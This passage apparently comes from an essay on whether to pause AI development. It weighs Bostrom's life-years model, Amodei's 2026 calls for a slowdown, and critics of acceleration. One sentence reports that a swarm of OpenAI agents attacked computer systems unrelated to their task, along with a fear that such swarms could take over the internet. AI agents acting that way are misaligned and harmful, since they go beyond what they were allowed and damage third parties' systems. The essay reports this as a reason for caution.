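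Grace's comparison is persuasive if AI's benefits are as large as its supporters believe, because later generations would want them too. But even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent could matter a great deal. In Bostrom's model, people who never get superintelligence lose 1,360 of a possible 1,400 years of life, almost as much as if it killed them. Each 1% chance of a permanent pause would therefore offset nearly one percentage point of reduced extinction risk. If AI would only extend the remaining 40 years to 60, it would offset about a third of a point. A pause that ends on a fixed date unless governments renew it would reduce this danger, though governments might keep renewing it.

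Another objection is that rivals would overtake whoever slows down. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because other companies would build it nearly as fast and authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought democracies could slow down slightly without being overtaken if they denied those countries advanced chips.

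If rivals continued at full speed, a pause by one company would delay cures very little, since patients could still use drugs discovered elsewhere. It would also do little to reduce the risk, and might increase it if the new leader were less careful. The objection is therefore more about safety and power than lost cures, and it is strongest against a pause by a single country or company. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, but he thinks current leads are only a few months. A longer pause would need an agreement that countries could verify, and he warns that enforcing one could create new dangers, from secret military programmes to a totalitarian system of control.

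### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei predicts some of the largest medical benefits in the debate, but he now wants to slow AI down. His June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous AI models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. In medicine, he wanted regulators to be less of an obstacle, because he worried that a drug approval system designed for slower progress would hold back AI's benefits. He expected AI to overload that system unless regulators reformed it.

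By September Amodei (2026) had gone further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." In the same essay he repeated his forecast of rapid cures and said that he had survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Altman joined the call.

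Amodei does not want to halt AI training. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and proposed agreements first between companies in democratic countries and then between governments worldwide. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. Under the first assumption in the table, a two-year delay would have to reduce the chance of everyone's death by about 0.73 percentage points to be worthwhile. If Amodei is right about the effect of the extra time, the delay would reduce the risk by much more than that, unless the risk is already very small.

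Bostrom reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly mean doom, propose an indefinite global ban on building it, though they seem to favour building it eventually. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent" and criticises both Bostrom's paper and an essay by Amodei for supporting it. According to the Center for Humane Technology, the physician Emilia Javorsky argues that companies are using a false promise of cures to justify a dangerous race.

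Amodei continued to promise cures after calling for a slowdown. He made his boldest forecast two months later, in the share-sale video. A two-year slowdown could use up a fifth of the decade he allowed, so he must either have already accounted for it or expect it to delay cures by less than two years.
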